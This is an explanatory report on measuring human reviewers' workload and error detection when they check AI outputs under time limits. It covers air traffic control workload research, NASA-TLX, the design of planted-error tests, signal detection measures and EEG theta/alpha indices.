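# Using EEG and Eye Tracking to Test Whether People Can Oversee AI Outputs Under Time Pressure

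## Mental workload, air traffic control and the review of AI outputs

Mental workload is the demand a task places on a person's limited attention and memory at a given moment. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have tried to measure it since the 1950s, and air traffic control was one of the first jobs they examined. Their instruments include electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, and eye tracking, which records gaze direction, pupil size and eyelid movement.

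The same instruments may be useful for a newer kind of work, reviewing the outputs of artificial intelligence (AI). Organisations that use AI often rely on a person to check outputs such as draft letters, computer code or proposed decisions on insurance claims, and to accept, correct or reject each one. This only helps if the reviewer catches errors, and a reviewer with too many outputs and too little time may stop catching them without anybody noticing. The practical question is whether a workload reading can show that this has happened.

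### The controller's task

An air traffic controller is responsible for a sector, which is a block of airspace with set boundaries. En route controllers handle aircraft cruising between airports. Controllers work from weather reports, radio conversations, flight strips (short records of each flight's history and plan) and a radar display that gives the altitude, speed and track of every aircraft in the sector (National Research Council, *The Future of Air Traffic Control*, 1998).

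Air traffic controllers' main duty is to keep aircraft apart. In *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection*, Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues (2025) trained 24 students on a simulated version of the job, with a safety limit of 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. In one scenario, an aircraft climbed towards the path of another, and the pair would break the limit after 140 seconds if nobody stepped in. To prevent that, a person has to notice that the two tracks converge, work out whether the aircraft will reach the same height at the same time, choose a remedy such as a change of altitude, and give the instruction in time for it to work.

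### Workload, vigilance, fatigue and underload

Workload depends on the person as well as the task. Twelve aircraft can be harder for one controller to handle than for another, depending on their skill and how they organise the work. *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* explains that the ergonomics standard ISO 10075-1 calls the outside pressures "mental stress" and their immediate effect on the person "mental strain". However, in *Human Mental Workload*, Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022) reviewed 68 definitions of workload and found none that the whole field accepts.

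A crude measure of workload is the time a task requires divided by the time available. If a careful check of an AI-written summary takes three minutes and the reviewer has two, the ratio is 1.5 and the reviewer must skip something. This ratio doesn't account for how tasks interfere with one another. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) points out that a controller can easily talk to a pilot while scanning the radar, but not while listening to another controller.

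Vigilance is the ability to keep detecting rare events over a long period of monitoring, and it can decline even when the task stays the same. In an experiment by Thackray and Touchstone, which the National Research Council describes, university students watched 16 simulated aircraft for two hours and looked for nine critical events in every half-hour. To notice that two aircraft on the same path shared an altitude, the students had to compare two figures. They missed about 4% of these cases in the first hour and 13% in the second, although traffic had not increased. They also took longer to detect the cases they caught, about 19 seconds at the start and 28 by the end. Yet they caught every simulated failure of a transponder, the device that reports an aircraft's altitude, because the display then showed "XXX" in place of a number.

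Fatigue is a reduction in a person's capacity that builds up with work and lost sleep. The National Research Council reports a study of 16 experienced radar operators at NORAD, the North American air defence command. The operators became slower to detect the harder kind of radar track as the watch went on, but only during the night shift and with one size of sector, so long monitoring alone did not produce the decline. Fatigue is also distinct from workload, since a reviewer can be tired even when the queue is easy. The two can have opposite effects on blinking. Navia and colleagues found that people blinked less as traffic increased, whereas fatigue typically makes people blink more.

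Underload occurs when a task demands so little that attention drifts from it. In 1990 the Canadian Aviation Safety Board studied 217 air traffic control incidents and found that most of the operational errors had happened when traffic complexity was low. Quiet periods may simply be more common than busy ones, so this count doesn't show that errors are more likely during them, but it does show that errors don't come only from overload. Malleable attentional resource theory, which Longo and colleagues include in their survey, may explain such errors as the result of a person's capacity for attention shrinking when the task demands little. However, monitoring a quiet screen does not necessarily feel easy. The National Research Council cites experiments in which dull monitoring imposed about as much workload as problem solving.

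A manager who confuses underload with overload will choose the wrong remedy, such as taking work away from a reviewer whose attention has drifted because they had too little to do. In *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026) reviewed 34 studies and concluded that current monitoring systems do not reliably distinguish underloaded controllers from overloaded ones.

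### Asking people about their workload

Researchers usually start measuring mental workload with a questionnaire, such as the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which researchers at NASA developed in the 1980s. People normally fill it in after a task. They mark six scales, each a line with 20 equal steps, which gives ratings from 0 to 100. Then, for each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, they pick the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they pick a scale becomes its weight. The table applies this procedure to invented answers from a reviewer who has just finished a hurried batch.

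| Scale | What the person rates | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task took | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure the pace created | 90 | 4 | 360 |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work to reach that level of performance | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Performance | How successful the person feels (a high number means poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
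| Frustration | How insecure, irritated or stressed the person felt | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Physical demand | How much pushing, pulling or other activity the task took | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 1,100, and dividing by 15, the sum of the weights, gives an overall workload of about 73. A plain average of the six ratings would be 56, because the negligible physical demand would then count as much as the time pressure. Researchers do not always use the weights; Navia and colleagues added up the unweighted ratings. There is no scale for fatigue, because NASA dropped the one in an earlier version as irrelevant to workload.

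The performance scale has a particular weakness when the task is to check work, because reviewers who miss an error do not know it and may sincerely report that they did well.

Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA) collects workload ratings during the task. Jordan and Brennen's *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)* describes a version in which a light comes on at the controller's position and the controller presses one of five keys to report their current workload. Navia and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 7 every two minutes. Such ratings are coarse, but they track workload. Fürstenau and Radüntz's *Power law model for subjective mental workload and validation through air traffic* (2021) found a regular mathematical relationship between controllers' ISA ratings and their radio communication. *An experimental evaluation of instantaneous self-assessment as a measure of workload* (1996)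 found that ISA ratings correlated with ratings from the end of the task and with heart rate variability.

Both questionnaires are poor at showing when workload changes. A single NASA-TLX score covers a whole period of work, so it cannot show which minute was difficult. More frequent ratings would help, but *Air Traffic Controller Workload Detection Based on EEG Signals* notes that they can disrupt people and add to their workload. A reviewer halfway through a difficult paragraph would have to respond to the prompt as well as follow the text.

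### Why researchers turned to the brain and the eyes

Workload has to be measured separately from errors because controllers adapt to keep their performance steady. A 1971 study by Sperandio showed that they spend less time on each aircraft when traffic rises unexpectedly. According to the National Research Council, they also drop minor tasks, widen the spacing between aircraft, keep some aircraft out of the sector or ask a colleague to take over part of the work. The error count can stay flat while these tactics use up the controller's spare capacity, so errors appear only once there are no tactics left.

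A measure that tracks effort could in principle give earlier warning. This is still partly theoretical, because the National Research Council found little direct evidence from real operations that errors rise with high workload, though it also warned against assuming there is no link.

An EEG cap holds electrodes against the scalp, and an amplifier records the voltage differences between them, typically hundreds of times a second. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of a very large number of nerve cells. Software separates the signal into rhythms and computes the strength, or power, of each one. Two of the most widely used rhythms are theta, at roughly 4 to 8 cycles a second, and alpha, at roughly 8 to 13. Researchers cannot tell from an EEG recording whether a reviewer believed a false sentence, because the signal does not show the content of thoughts.

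An eye tracker uses a camera, usually with infrared light, to estimate where on the screen a person is looking and how wide the pupils are. Navia and colleagues used one that took 30 readings a second. They counted a fixation (a short period in which the gaze rests on one place) when the gaze stayed within one degree for at least 0.1 seconds, and a blink when the eye data disappeared for 0.1 to 0.6 seconds. Neither EEG nor eye tracking requires the person to stop and answer a question. Of the 34 studies that Aich and colleagues reviewed, 20 used EEG and 17 used eye tracking, but none used data from live operations to validate a model that predicts vigilance.

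Automation is another reason to measure controllers directly. As computers take over routine control, controllers shift from active operation to monitoring, and they may do nothing visible for long periods whether or not they are paying attention. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* reports lower vigilance under high automation. Aich and colleagues point out that such lapses in attention leave nothing in the logs for an investigator to recover.

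### Controllers and reviewers compared

Reviewers of AI outputs already work at the levels of automation that air traffic controllers are moving toward. The National Research Council ranks automation on a ten-level scale. A reviewer who must approve every output works at level 5, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. A reviewer who can only stop an output before a deadline works at level 6, where the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion. Controllers still had fairly direct control over their aircraft when the Council described their work in 1997.

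Air traffic controllers and reviewers of AI outputs both search for rare errors under time limits, which people do poorly. The National Research Council lists detecting unexpected, infrequent events among controllers' known weaknesses. It also describes experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people were worse at noticing failures when a highly reliable automated system did a task than when they did it by hand, especially if they had other things to do. One likely cause is overreliance, which means accepting automated outputs without checking them enough.

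Better AI may therefore make review harder. Suppose a reviewer checks 40 outputs an hour. If one output in 20 contains an error, the reviewer encounters an error every half-hour on average. If the AI improves to one error in 500, the average gap grows to twelve and a half hours, and a reviewer who approved everything unread would have a slightly better than even chance of approving no errors in an eight-hour shift.

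However, air traffic controllers and reviewers of AI outputs look at quite different material. A radar picture moves, and the separation limit is a known number, so a computer can establish to the second when two aircraft came too close. An AI output is often text, and the reviewer has to work out whether it is correct. A wrong date in a fluent summary looks just like a right one, so to find it the reviewer must return to the source document or already know the answer. The wrong date is therefore much more like the matching altitudes that Thackray and Touchstone's students began to miss than like the "XXX" they always saw. Nothing on the screen shows afterwards that an error got through, so a test of review needs planted errors, which are known mistakes that the experimenter has put into the material and can count.

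Time pressure also affects controllers and reviewers differently. When controllers spend less time on each aircraft, the distances between aircraft on the radar show whether they are still spending enough. A reviewer can meet almost any deadline by skimming, and an empty queue doesn't show whether anyone checked what was in it. Skimming also takes less effort, so a low workload reading could come from a reviewer who is coping comfortably or from one who has given up checking. None of the controller studies described here had anyone check AI-written text, so they don't show how often each would occur. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to compare the reading with the errors each reviewer caught and missed over the same minutes.

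## Designing a review test with planted errors and time limits

Laws and company policies call for "meaningful" or "effective" human oversight but don't define either term numerically, so an experimenter testing oversight has to choose something to count. The European Union's AI Act is a useful starting point because it lists what an overseer should be able to do.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five abilities that an overseer must have, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output),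 interpret outputs correctly, disregard or reverse any output, and stop the system.

These requirements are not yet binding. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (summarised by the law firm Cooley). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products under Annex I.

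The Act doesn't set a pass mark either. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define clear standards for when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise their own automation bias.

### What a test of error-catching covers

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and derives four conditions that an overseer has to meet. Causal power means being able to change the outcome, which an overseer cannot do if the stop button is broken or nobody acts on their objections. Epistemic access means knowing enough to see that something is wrong and what to do about it. Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it out, which a person whose mind has wandered cannot reliably do. Fitting intentions means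 wanting to reduce the risk. Time pressure threatens epistemic access and causal power, because an overseer with only seconds to act may fail to understand a warning or to reach the stop button in time.

A planted-error test mainly measures epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues match the legal text to their conditions. The table repeats those matches and adds what a planted-error test can show.

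| Ability in Article 14 | Condition it depends on | What a planted-error test shows |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice anomalies | Epistemic access | Whether the reviewer notices the kinds of error planted |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Epistemic access, self-control | Whether wrong outputs get through, though not why |
| Interpret outputs correctly | Epistemic access | A part of it, since a misread output often leads to a miss or a false alarm |
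| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Causal power, self-control | Whether the reviewer rejects the output, but not whether the rejection takes effect |
| Stop the system | Causal power, self-control | Nothing |

Fitting intentions have no direct counterpart in Article 14. A test is also a poor way to assess them, since a reviewer's motives in a study may differ from their motives at work.

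Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly separate monitoring, in which the overseer notices signs of a problem, from intervention, which depends on authority, skill, willingness and the availability of a remedy. A reviewer who catches every planted error may still protect nobody if they lack permission to reject outputs or if their employer rewards quick approval. An organisation has to check intervention separately, for instance by tracking a sample of rejected outputs to see whether anyone used them anyway.

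### Planting errors that look real

Breast cancer screening is a good model. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary work over nine months. The images came from real patients but carried fictitious names and dates of birth. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, and none reported recognising an inserted case. Some of the cancer cases were images that a radiologist had passed as normal a year or two before a later screening found the disease.

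The equivalent in AI review is an error that the system made and somebody missed. There will rarely be enough of these, so the experimenter also has to alter correct outputs, for example by changing a date, reversing a recommendation or removing a condition from a summary of a contract. The alteration should not be recognizable as an edit. One precaution is to make harmless edits of about the same size in some correct outputs, so that reviewers can't learn to spot the editing instead of the error.

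The planted errors should include omissions, which are easy to forget when inventing mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. People may not share this weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which physicians caught omissions and objective errors at about the same rate. But they caught only a quarter to a third of them, so a test without omissions would leave out a kind of error that human reviewers often miss.

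Each planted error must also be one the reviewer could find. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) replaced 34 of an AI system's scores for teaching videos with wrong ones, then asked 12 experts to check the system's scores. They later excluded eight of the 34 because the experts disagreed on the right score or because nobody could have spotted the error from the video alone. In a test with AI-written summaries, the same rule would exclude any error the reviewer cannot establish from the output and the source documents they have.

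### Grading difficulty

A review test needs planted errors that range from subtle to blatant. If every error is blatant, reviewers will catch nearly all of them at any speed, and if every error is obscure, they will miss them even with unlimited time, so in either case a time limit will appear to make no difference. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of several grades, from subtle to blatant, in scientific papers, and almost every AI reviewer's average detection rate rose as the errors became more blatant.

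An expert's ratings can be a poor guide to how hard an error is to find. In Evans and colleagues' study, a radiologist rated the difficulty of each cancer in advance. The hospital's radiologists missed 15 of the cancers during normal work, and each of the six radiologists who looked again in a laboratory found the same seven of those 15. These seven should have had lower difficulty ratings than the other eight, but six of the seven were rated 4 or 5, compared with three of the eight. The numbers are tiny, but they are a reason to grade errors by how many reviewers find them. A handful of pilot reviewers, who do not take part in the main test, can check the material without a time limit. An error that nine in ten of them catch is easy, and one that only half of them catch is hard. The experimenter should drop errors that none of them find.

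It also helps to record what a reviewer must do to find each error. Some errors are visible in the output itself, such as a total that doesn't match the figures above it. Others require checking the source, and finding an omission may require reading all of it. Time limits are likely to affect these kinds of errors differently.

### Establishing which outputs are correct

The outputs with planted errors are known to be wrong, but the remaining outputs will probably contain some of the AI system's own mistakes. Flagging one of those should count as a correct detection rather than a false alarm.

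Evans and colleagues used biopsies to confirm the cancers, and at least two further years without signs of cancer to support the normal cases. Text has no equivalent test. The nearest substitute is for two experts to independently check each supposedly correct output against its sources before the test begins, with no time limit. After the test, another expert should recheck every apparent false alarm without knowing who flagged it or under what time limit.

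Dong and colleagues excluded six of their 86 unaltered AI scores from the false-alarm count because they were more than a point away from the reference. The reference had a weakness, since the researcher who set it had also read the AI's comments. They therefore also judged the AI system's accuracy against the average of the scores the experts had given before seeing the AI's.

Reviewers should mark where the error is, as the radiologists did with lesions. Otherwise someone who rejects a medical summary because of its tone will get credit for catching a wrong dose they never noticed. Counting is simplest if each output contains at most one planted error.

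### Rare errors are easier to miss

More planted errors give a more precise result, but people behave differently when errors are common. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets in a visual search when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Evans and colleagues found much the same among professionals. Their inserted cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and at that rate the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one sitting, half of them cancers, and missed 12% of the cancers. The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists were doing their ordinary work in the first condition and knew they were in a study in the second. A closer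 comparison would be hard to run, since radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They found that rarity makes people much less willing to report a target but has no consistent effect on how well they can tell targets from non-targets. The size of the drop in willingness is somewhat uncertain because smaller studies tended to report larger drops, which could be a sign of publication bias.

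A test in which one output in five is wrong will therefore tend to overstate how well reviewers catch errors if they meet only one in 500 at work. Matching the real rate usually takes too long. At an error rate of 1%, a test with 40 planted errors needs 4,000 outputs, which would take 100 hours at 40 an hour. A reasonable compromise is to use a high error rate but keep it the same at every time limit. The comparison between time limits is then fair, even though the catch rates don't carry over to ordinary work. To estimate catch rates in ordinary work, an organisation can plant a few errors a week in the real queue over many months, as Evans and colleagues did, provided that it intercepts every planted error before anyone acts on it.

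Planting errors also changes the behaviour being measured. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a rare letter T among Ls. When the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T among the ordinary ones, and pointed out the T after each response, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. In a second experiment, the students looked for both Ts and Os. When the extra displays contained only one of the two letters, the students got no better at finding the other. Similarly, if most of the planted errors in a review test are wrong dates, people may get better at checking dates, and the test may overstate how well they would catch other errors. The mix of planted errors should resemble the mix that the AI system produces in practice.

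Reviewers should not learn their results until the test is over. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item makes people even more reluctant to report rare targets, and most reviewers get no such feedback at work. The instructions reviewers get before the test also matter. Dong and colleagues warned their experts that the AI could be wrong, but did not mention that some errors were planted.

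### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and sensitivity

The catch rate is the share of planted errors that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that they flag. The catch rate means little on its own, because a reviewer who flags everything scores 100%. Litvak's benchmark did not count false alarms, so it can't distinguish a discerning system from one that flags everything.

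Signal detection theory combines the two rates. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to detecting inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. The theory assumes that each output seems wrong to the reviewer to some degree. Errors seem more wrong on average, but some correct outputs seem more wrong than some errors. The reviewer flags any output that seems wrong enough to exceed a personal threshold.

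Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression from errors and the average impression from correct outputs, in standard deviations. The response criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell errors from correct outputs. A positive c means they lean towards approving. Psychologists call this a "conservative" criterion because the person is reluctant to report a target. In AI review, "lenient" is a less confusing term, since such a reviewer lets more outputs pass.

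Suppose a reviewer checks 200 outputs without time pressure, then a matched set of 200 under a tight deadline. In each set, 40 outputs contain a planted error and 160 are correct. The results below are invented.

| | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 34 of 40 (85%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| False alarms | 16 of 160 (10%) | 8 of 160 (5%) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.04 + 1.28 = 2.32 | 0.13 + 1.64 = 1.77 |
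| Criterion, c | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| All decisions correct | 178 of 200 (89%) | 174 of 200 (87%) |
| Flags that were correct | 34 of 50 (68%) | 22 of 30 (73%) |

The number of errors that get through triples, from 6 to 18, but the last two rows show how a manager could overlook this. Overall accuracy barely falls, because most outputs are correct and the hurried reviewer approves more of them. The reviewer's flags even become more reliable.

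The catch rate alone exaggerates how much worse the reviewer has become at recognising errors, because most of the drop comes from leniency. If sensitivity had stayed at 2.32 and only the criterion had moved to 0.76, the reviewer would have caught about 26 errors. If the criterion had stayed at 0.12 and only sensitivity had fallen to 1.77, they would have caught about 31. The cause matters for the remedy because a reviewer who has become lenient may respond to an instruction to flag anything doubtful, whereas one who can no longer tell errors from correct outputs probably needs more time.

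Evans and colleagues' radiologists had false-alarm rates of 20% in ordinary work and 27% in the laboratory. For these mammogram readings, the same formulas give a c of about 0.16 in ordinary work and −0.28 in the laboratory. As expected, the radiologists were more inclined to call a mammogram normal when cancers were rare. The formulas give a d′ of about 1.4 in ordinary work and 1.8 in the laboratory, but with only 50 cases of each kind in the clinic, the difference could easily be due to chance.

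### How much 40 errors can show

Chance is also a serious problem in the worked example. A catch rate of 34 out of 40 is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 93%. A catch rate of 22 out of 40 is 55%, with an interval of about 40% to 69%. The catch rate has almost certainly fallen, but the fall could be as small as 10 percentage points or as large as 47.

The estimate of sensitivity is less certain still. The drop in d′ is 0.55, with an interval from roughly −0.2 to 1.3, so this reviewer's ability to recognise errors may not have changed at all. The rise in c is 0.64, with an interval from roughly 0.3 to 1.0, which is much harder to attribute to chance. With one reviewer and 40 errors per condition, one can therefore conclude that time pressure made the reviewer more lenient, but not that it made them less sensitive. Four times as many planted errors would narrow the interval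 around a 55% catch rate to between 47% and 63%. However, this would require each reviewer to check 800 outputs at each time limit, which few people will do, so in practice the experimenter has to recruit more reviewers and combine their results.

The formulas also fail when a reviewer catches every error or raises no false alarms, because z is then infinite. Caruso and colleagues used a standard correction, which replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items used to calculate the rate. A reviewer who caught all 40 errors would get a catch rate of 98.75%.

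Reviewers can also give a confidence rating instead of a yes or no, so that the result does not depend on one threshold. Dong and colleagues' experts rated their agreement with each AI score from 1 to 5, which gave an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.77. This means, roughly, that if one planted score and one sound score are picked at random, there is a 77% chance that the experts agreed less with the planted one. Guessing would give 50%.

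### Imposing time pressure

*Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* reviews several ways experimenters have created time pressure. Some tell people to work fast, but each person may interpret that differently. Others set the same limit for everyone in a group. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, for example, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave some participants five seconds for each X-ray image and others ten. Others measure how long each person takes without a limit and base that person's deadline on the result.

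Whether reviewers should all get the same time limit or each get a personal one depends on the purpose of the test. If an employer wants to know whether its staff can check a claim in 60 seconds, everyone should get 60 seconds. If the aim is to find out how time pressure affects a reviewer's brain activity, gaze and errors, personal limits are better, because a limit that is comfortable for a fast reader may be impossible for a slow one. Long outputs also need more time than short ones. Suppose the pilot reviewers took a median of 120 seconds over an output, and one reviewer usually needs 80% of the pilot group's time. That reviewer's normal time for the output would be 96 seconds, so a limit of half the normal time would be 48 seconds.

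A deadline for each item lets the experimenter control how long the reviewer spends on it. The experimenter must decide in advance what happens when time runs out. If the system then releases the output, as it would in a workplace where the reviewer has limited time to object, a planted error that the reviewer hasn't ruled on counts as a miss. The experimenter should still record it separately from an error that the reviewer approved.

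A growing queue is closer to many real jobs than deadlines are. If outputs arrive every 60 seconds and a careful check takes 90, then after half an hour the reviewer has checked 20 of the 30 arrivals and ten are waiting. The reviewer can work faster, skim the outputs that look routine, or let the backlog grow, and knowing which they choose is useful. However, the pressure rises as the session goes on, so its effects are hard to separate from those of fatigue. It makes sense to use deadlines first, to learn how error detection depends on the time available, and then to use a queue to check whether reviewers who control their own pace have the same problems.

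### Varying time and nothing else

A workable design has four levels of time pressure: no limit, and limits of 75%, 50% and 33% of the reviewer's normal time. For someone who normally takes 90 seconds, the limits are about 68, 45 and 30 seconds. Researchers must measure each reviewer's normal time in an earlier practice session with different outputs. The main test must still include the untimed level, because people get faster with practice, so the practice session would not be a fair baseline.

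To keep difficulty constant, the experimenter prepares four sets of 200 outputs, each with 40 planted errors of the same types and grades. One group of reviewers sees the first set untimed, another sees it at 75%, and so on, until each set has appeared equally often at each level, so that any remaining differences between the sets average out. No reviewer sees the same output twice. Using shorter or simpler outputs at the tighter limits so that people can finish would be a mistake. Caruso and colleagues suspect that a similar practice, common in laboratory searches with strict deadlines, may explain why they found no clear effect of time limits.

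Fatigue is harder to remove because the conditions differ in length. With 200 outputs at each time limit, the untimed condition lasts five hours and the tightest one an hour and forty minutes, so reviewers would get most tired in the untimed condition. Misses could then rise with time on task, as they did for Thackray and Touchstone's students, and hide the effect of the deadline. The remedy is to split the work into short blocks and mix the time limits within each session.

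The untimed level is A, and the successively tighter ones are B, C and D. Each session can run the four levels in blocks of 25 outputs, take a break, and then repeat them in reverse order. Each level then has the same average position in the session, so gradual tiring affects them all about equally. The four days start with the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, and different reviewers take the days in a different sequence. Psychologists call this counterbalancing. Each session takes a little over three hours of checking, and after four sessions every reviewer has met 40 planted errors at each level. The number of errors should vary around an average of five per block, so that reviewers can't tell when they have found them all.

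The screen should look the same in the timed and untimed blocks. If a countdown appears only in the timed blocks, people will glance at it, and the eye tracker will record a difference unrelated to how they review. Showing a clock that counts up in the untimed blocks solves most of this problem.

### Finding the level at which catches fall

Before the test, the experimenter should decide how large a drop in the catch rate will mark the threshold, for instance 10 percentage points below the untimed rate. Choosing the size afterwards makes it too easy to mistake noise for a threshold. Suppose that 16 reviewers together catch 86% of planted errors untimed, 84% at three-quarters of their normal time, 70% at half and 52% at a third. A straight line between the three-quarters and half-time results crosses 76%, which is 10 points below the untimed rate, at about 60% of normal time, or about 55 seconds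 for a reviewer who usually takes 90. A second round that includes a 60% time limit can test that estimate. The experimenter should calculate the uncertainty with a statistical model that allows for differences between reviewers and between errors, since 640 decisions by 16 people are not independent.

The straight line is a convenient simplification, and the real curve may have steps. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked drafts of company financial figures and could look up a limited number of entries in the companies' accounts. It caught every faulty draft with nine lookups, 48% with three, 32% with one and none without any. People with a deadline may skim, which the model could not do, but they too will have to skip the checks that no longer fit into the time. Separate curves would therefore be useful for errors visible in the output itself and errors that require checking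 the source, because the second curve will probably drop at a longer time limit than the first.

Each point on the curve should also be reported with its d′, its c and the time reviewers actually used. If they had 68 seconds and typically decided after 40, the deadline did not force their misses, which more likely came from boredom or overreliance. If c rises at 75% of normal time but d′ does not fall until 50%, reviewers start approving doubtful outputs well before their ability to recognise errors declines.

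## Recording EEG and computing a workload index

Most EEG workload indices combine theta and alpha power into one number. Computing that number requires many choices about how to filter, clean and label the data. Some of these choices can make an index look almost perfect when it measures something other than workload.

### Why theta and alpha change with workload

An electrode's name gives its position. The letters F, C, P and O stand for the frontal, central, parietal and occipital parts of the head, from front to back. Odd numbers mark the left side, even numbers the right, and z the midline.

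When a task gets harder, theta power tends to rise at frontal electrodes and alpha power tends to fall at parietal ones, for reasons that are not fully understood. According to *Let Complexity Bring Clarity*, frontal theta seems to reflect a need for cognitive control, which roughly means directing attention deliberately instead of relying on habit. *Subjective semantic surprise resulting from divided attention biases evaluations* links theta to taking in new information, and the fall in alpha to retrieving information from memory. A reviewer who keeps a contract clause in mind while looking for it in the source probably does all three.

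John, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Unravelling the Physiological Correlates of Mental Workload Variations*, gave 24 volunteers two tasks that resemble parts of an air traffic controller's job. In the tracking task, they kept track of one, three or five dots among identical moving dots. In the collision task, they watched 6, 12 or 18 dots and clicked on the two that were about to collide. The difficulty changed at random from trial to trial, so tiredness can't explain the results. Frontal theta rose with difficulty in both tasks. Parietal alpha fell only in the collision task. In the tracking task, alpha fell at the occipital electrodes, which sit over the part of the brain that handles vision. *Tracking of Mental Workload with a Mobile EEG Sensor* reports a significant fall in alpha only in the occipital region. Reviewing text is a visual task, so a test of reviewers should include occipital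 electrodes.

Many things besides workload change these rhythms. Theta also rises with fatigue and sleepiness, and briefly after a surprise. Alpha rises when people close their eyes, as *Electroencephalographic Workload Indicators During Teleoperation of an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* notes, and when they become drowsy. Alpha can also rise with workload, contrary to the usual pattern, as it did in *Correlation Between Physiological and Performance-Based Metrics to Estimate Pilots' Cognitive Workload*.

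The result can also depend on whether researchers use absolute or relative power. In the driving study *Evaluating Pro- and Re-Active Driving Behavior by Means of the EEG*, absolute theta power rose as the task got easier, but theta's share of total power fell because total power rose proportionally more. It is best to choose one measure before the test, since an experimenter who tries both could support either conclusion by reporting only the measure that fits it.

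### The theta-to-alpha ratio

The simplest index divides frontal theta power by parietal alpha power. The values below are invented, and power is in microvolts squared.

| What the reviewer is doing | Frontal theta | Parietal alpha | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking an easy output, alert | 6 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Checking a hard output, alert | 9 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Checking an easy output, drowsy | 9 | 15 | 0.6 |
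| Resting with eyes closed | 6 | 30 | 0.2 |

The ratio more than doubles when the output is hard. Unlike either power alone, it is unaffected by anything that strengthens or weakens the whole recording by the same factor.

However, the drowsy reviewer gets the same ratio as the alert one, even though both underlying powers are 50% higher. The experimenter should therefore keep the two powers as well as the ratio. Because people differ a lot in how much alpha they produce, it is more useful to compare a reviewer's ratio with their own under other conditions than with another reviewer's.

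### From 15 electrodes to clean two-second windows

Di Flumeri and colleagues used a more elaborate method in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* to compute a vigilance index for 14 professional controllers. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) had already used nearly the same steps in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* to compute a workload index for 12 controller students. The two teams share members. Di Flumeri and three of his co-authors worked for a company called BrainSigns and had patented the method's central algorithm, so they had a commercial interest in its success.

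Di Flumeri and colleagues placed 15 electrodes on the head: one on the forehead (Fpz) to detect blinks, nine more towards the front, and five over the central and parietal areas. The amplifier took 256 readings a second. A filter then kept only frequencies between 1 and 30 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second), which removed slow drifts in voltage and much of the electrical activity from muscles.

Next, software removed the blinks, which produce large, slow voltage changes that spread across the front of the head and overlap with theta. It used the forehead electrode to detect each blink, estimated how much of it had reached the other electrodes, and subtracted that amount. It left the stretches without blinks unchanged. This step is especially important in a workload study because people blink less as traffic increases. Any blinks left in the data would therefore add less false theta at high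 workload and could hide a real rise in theta.

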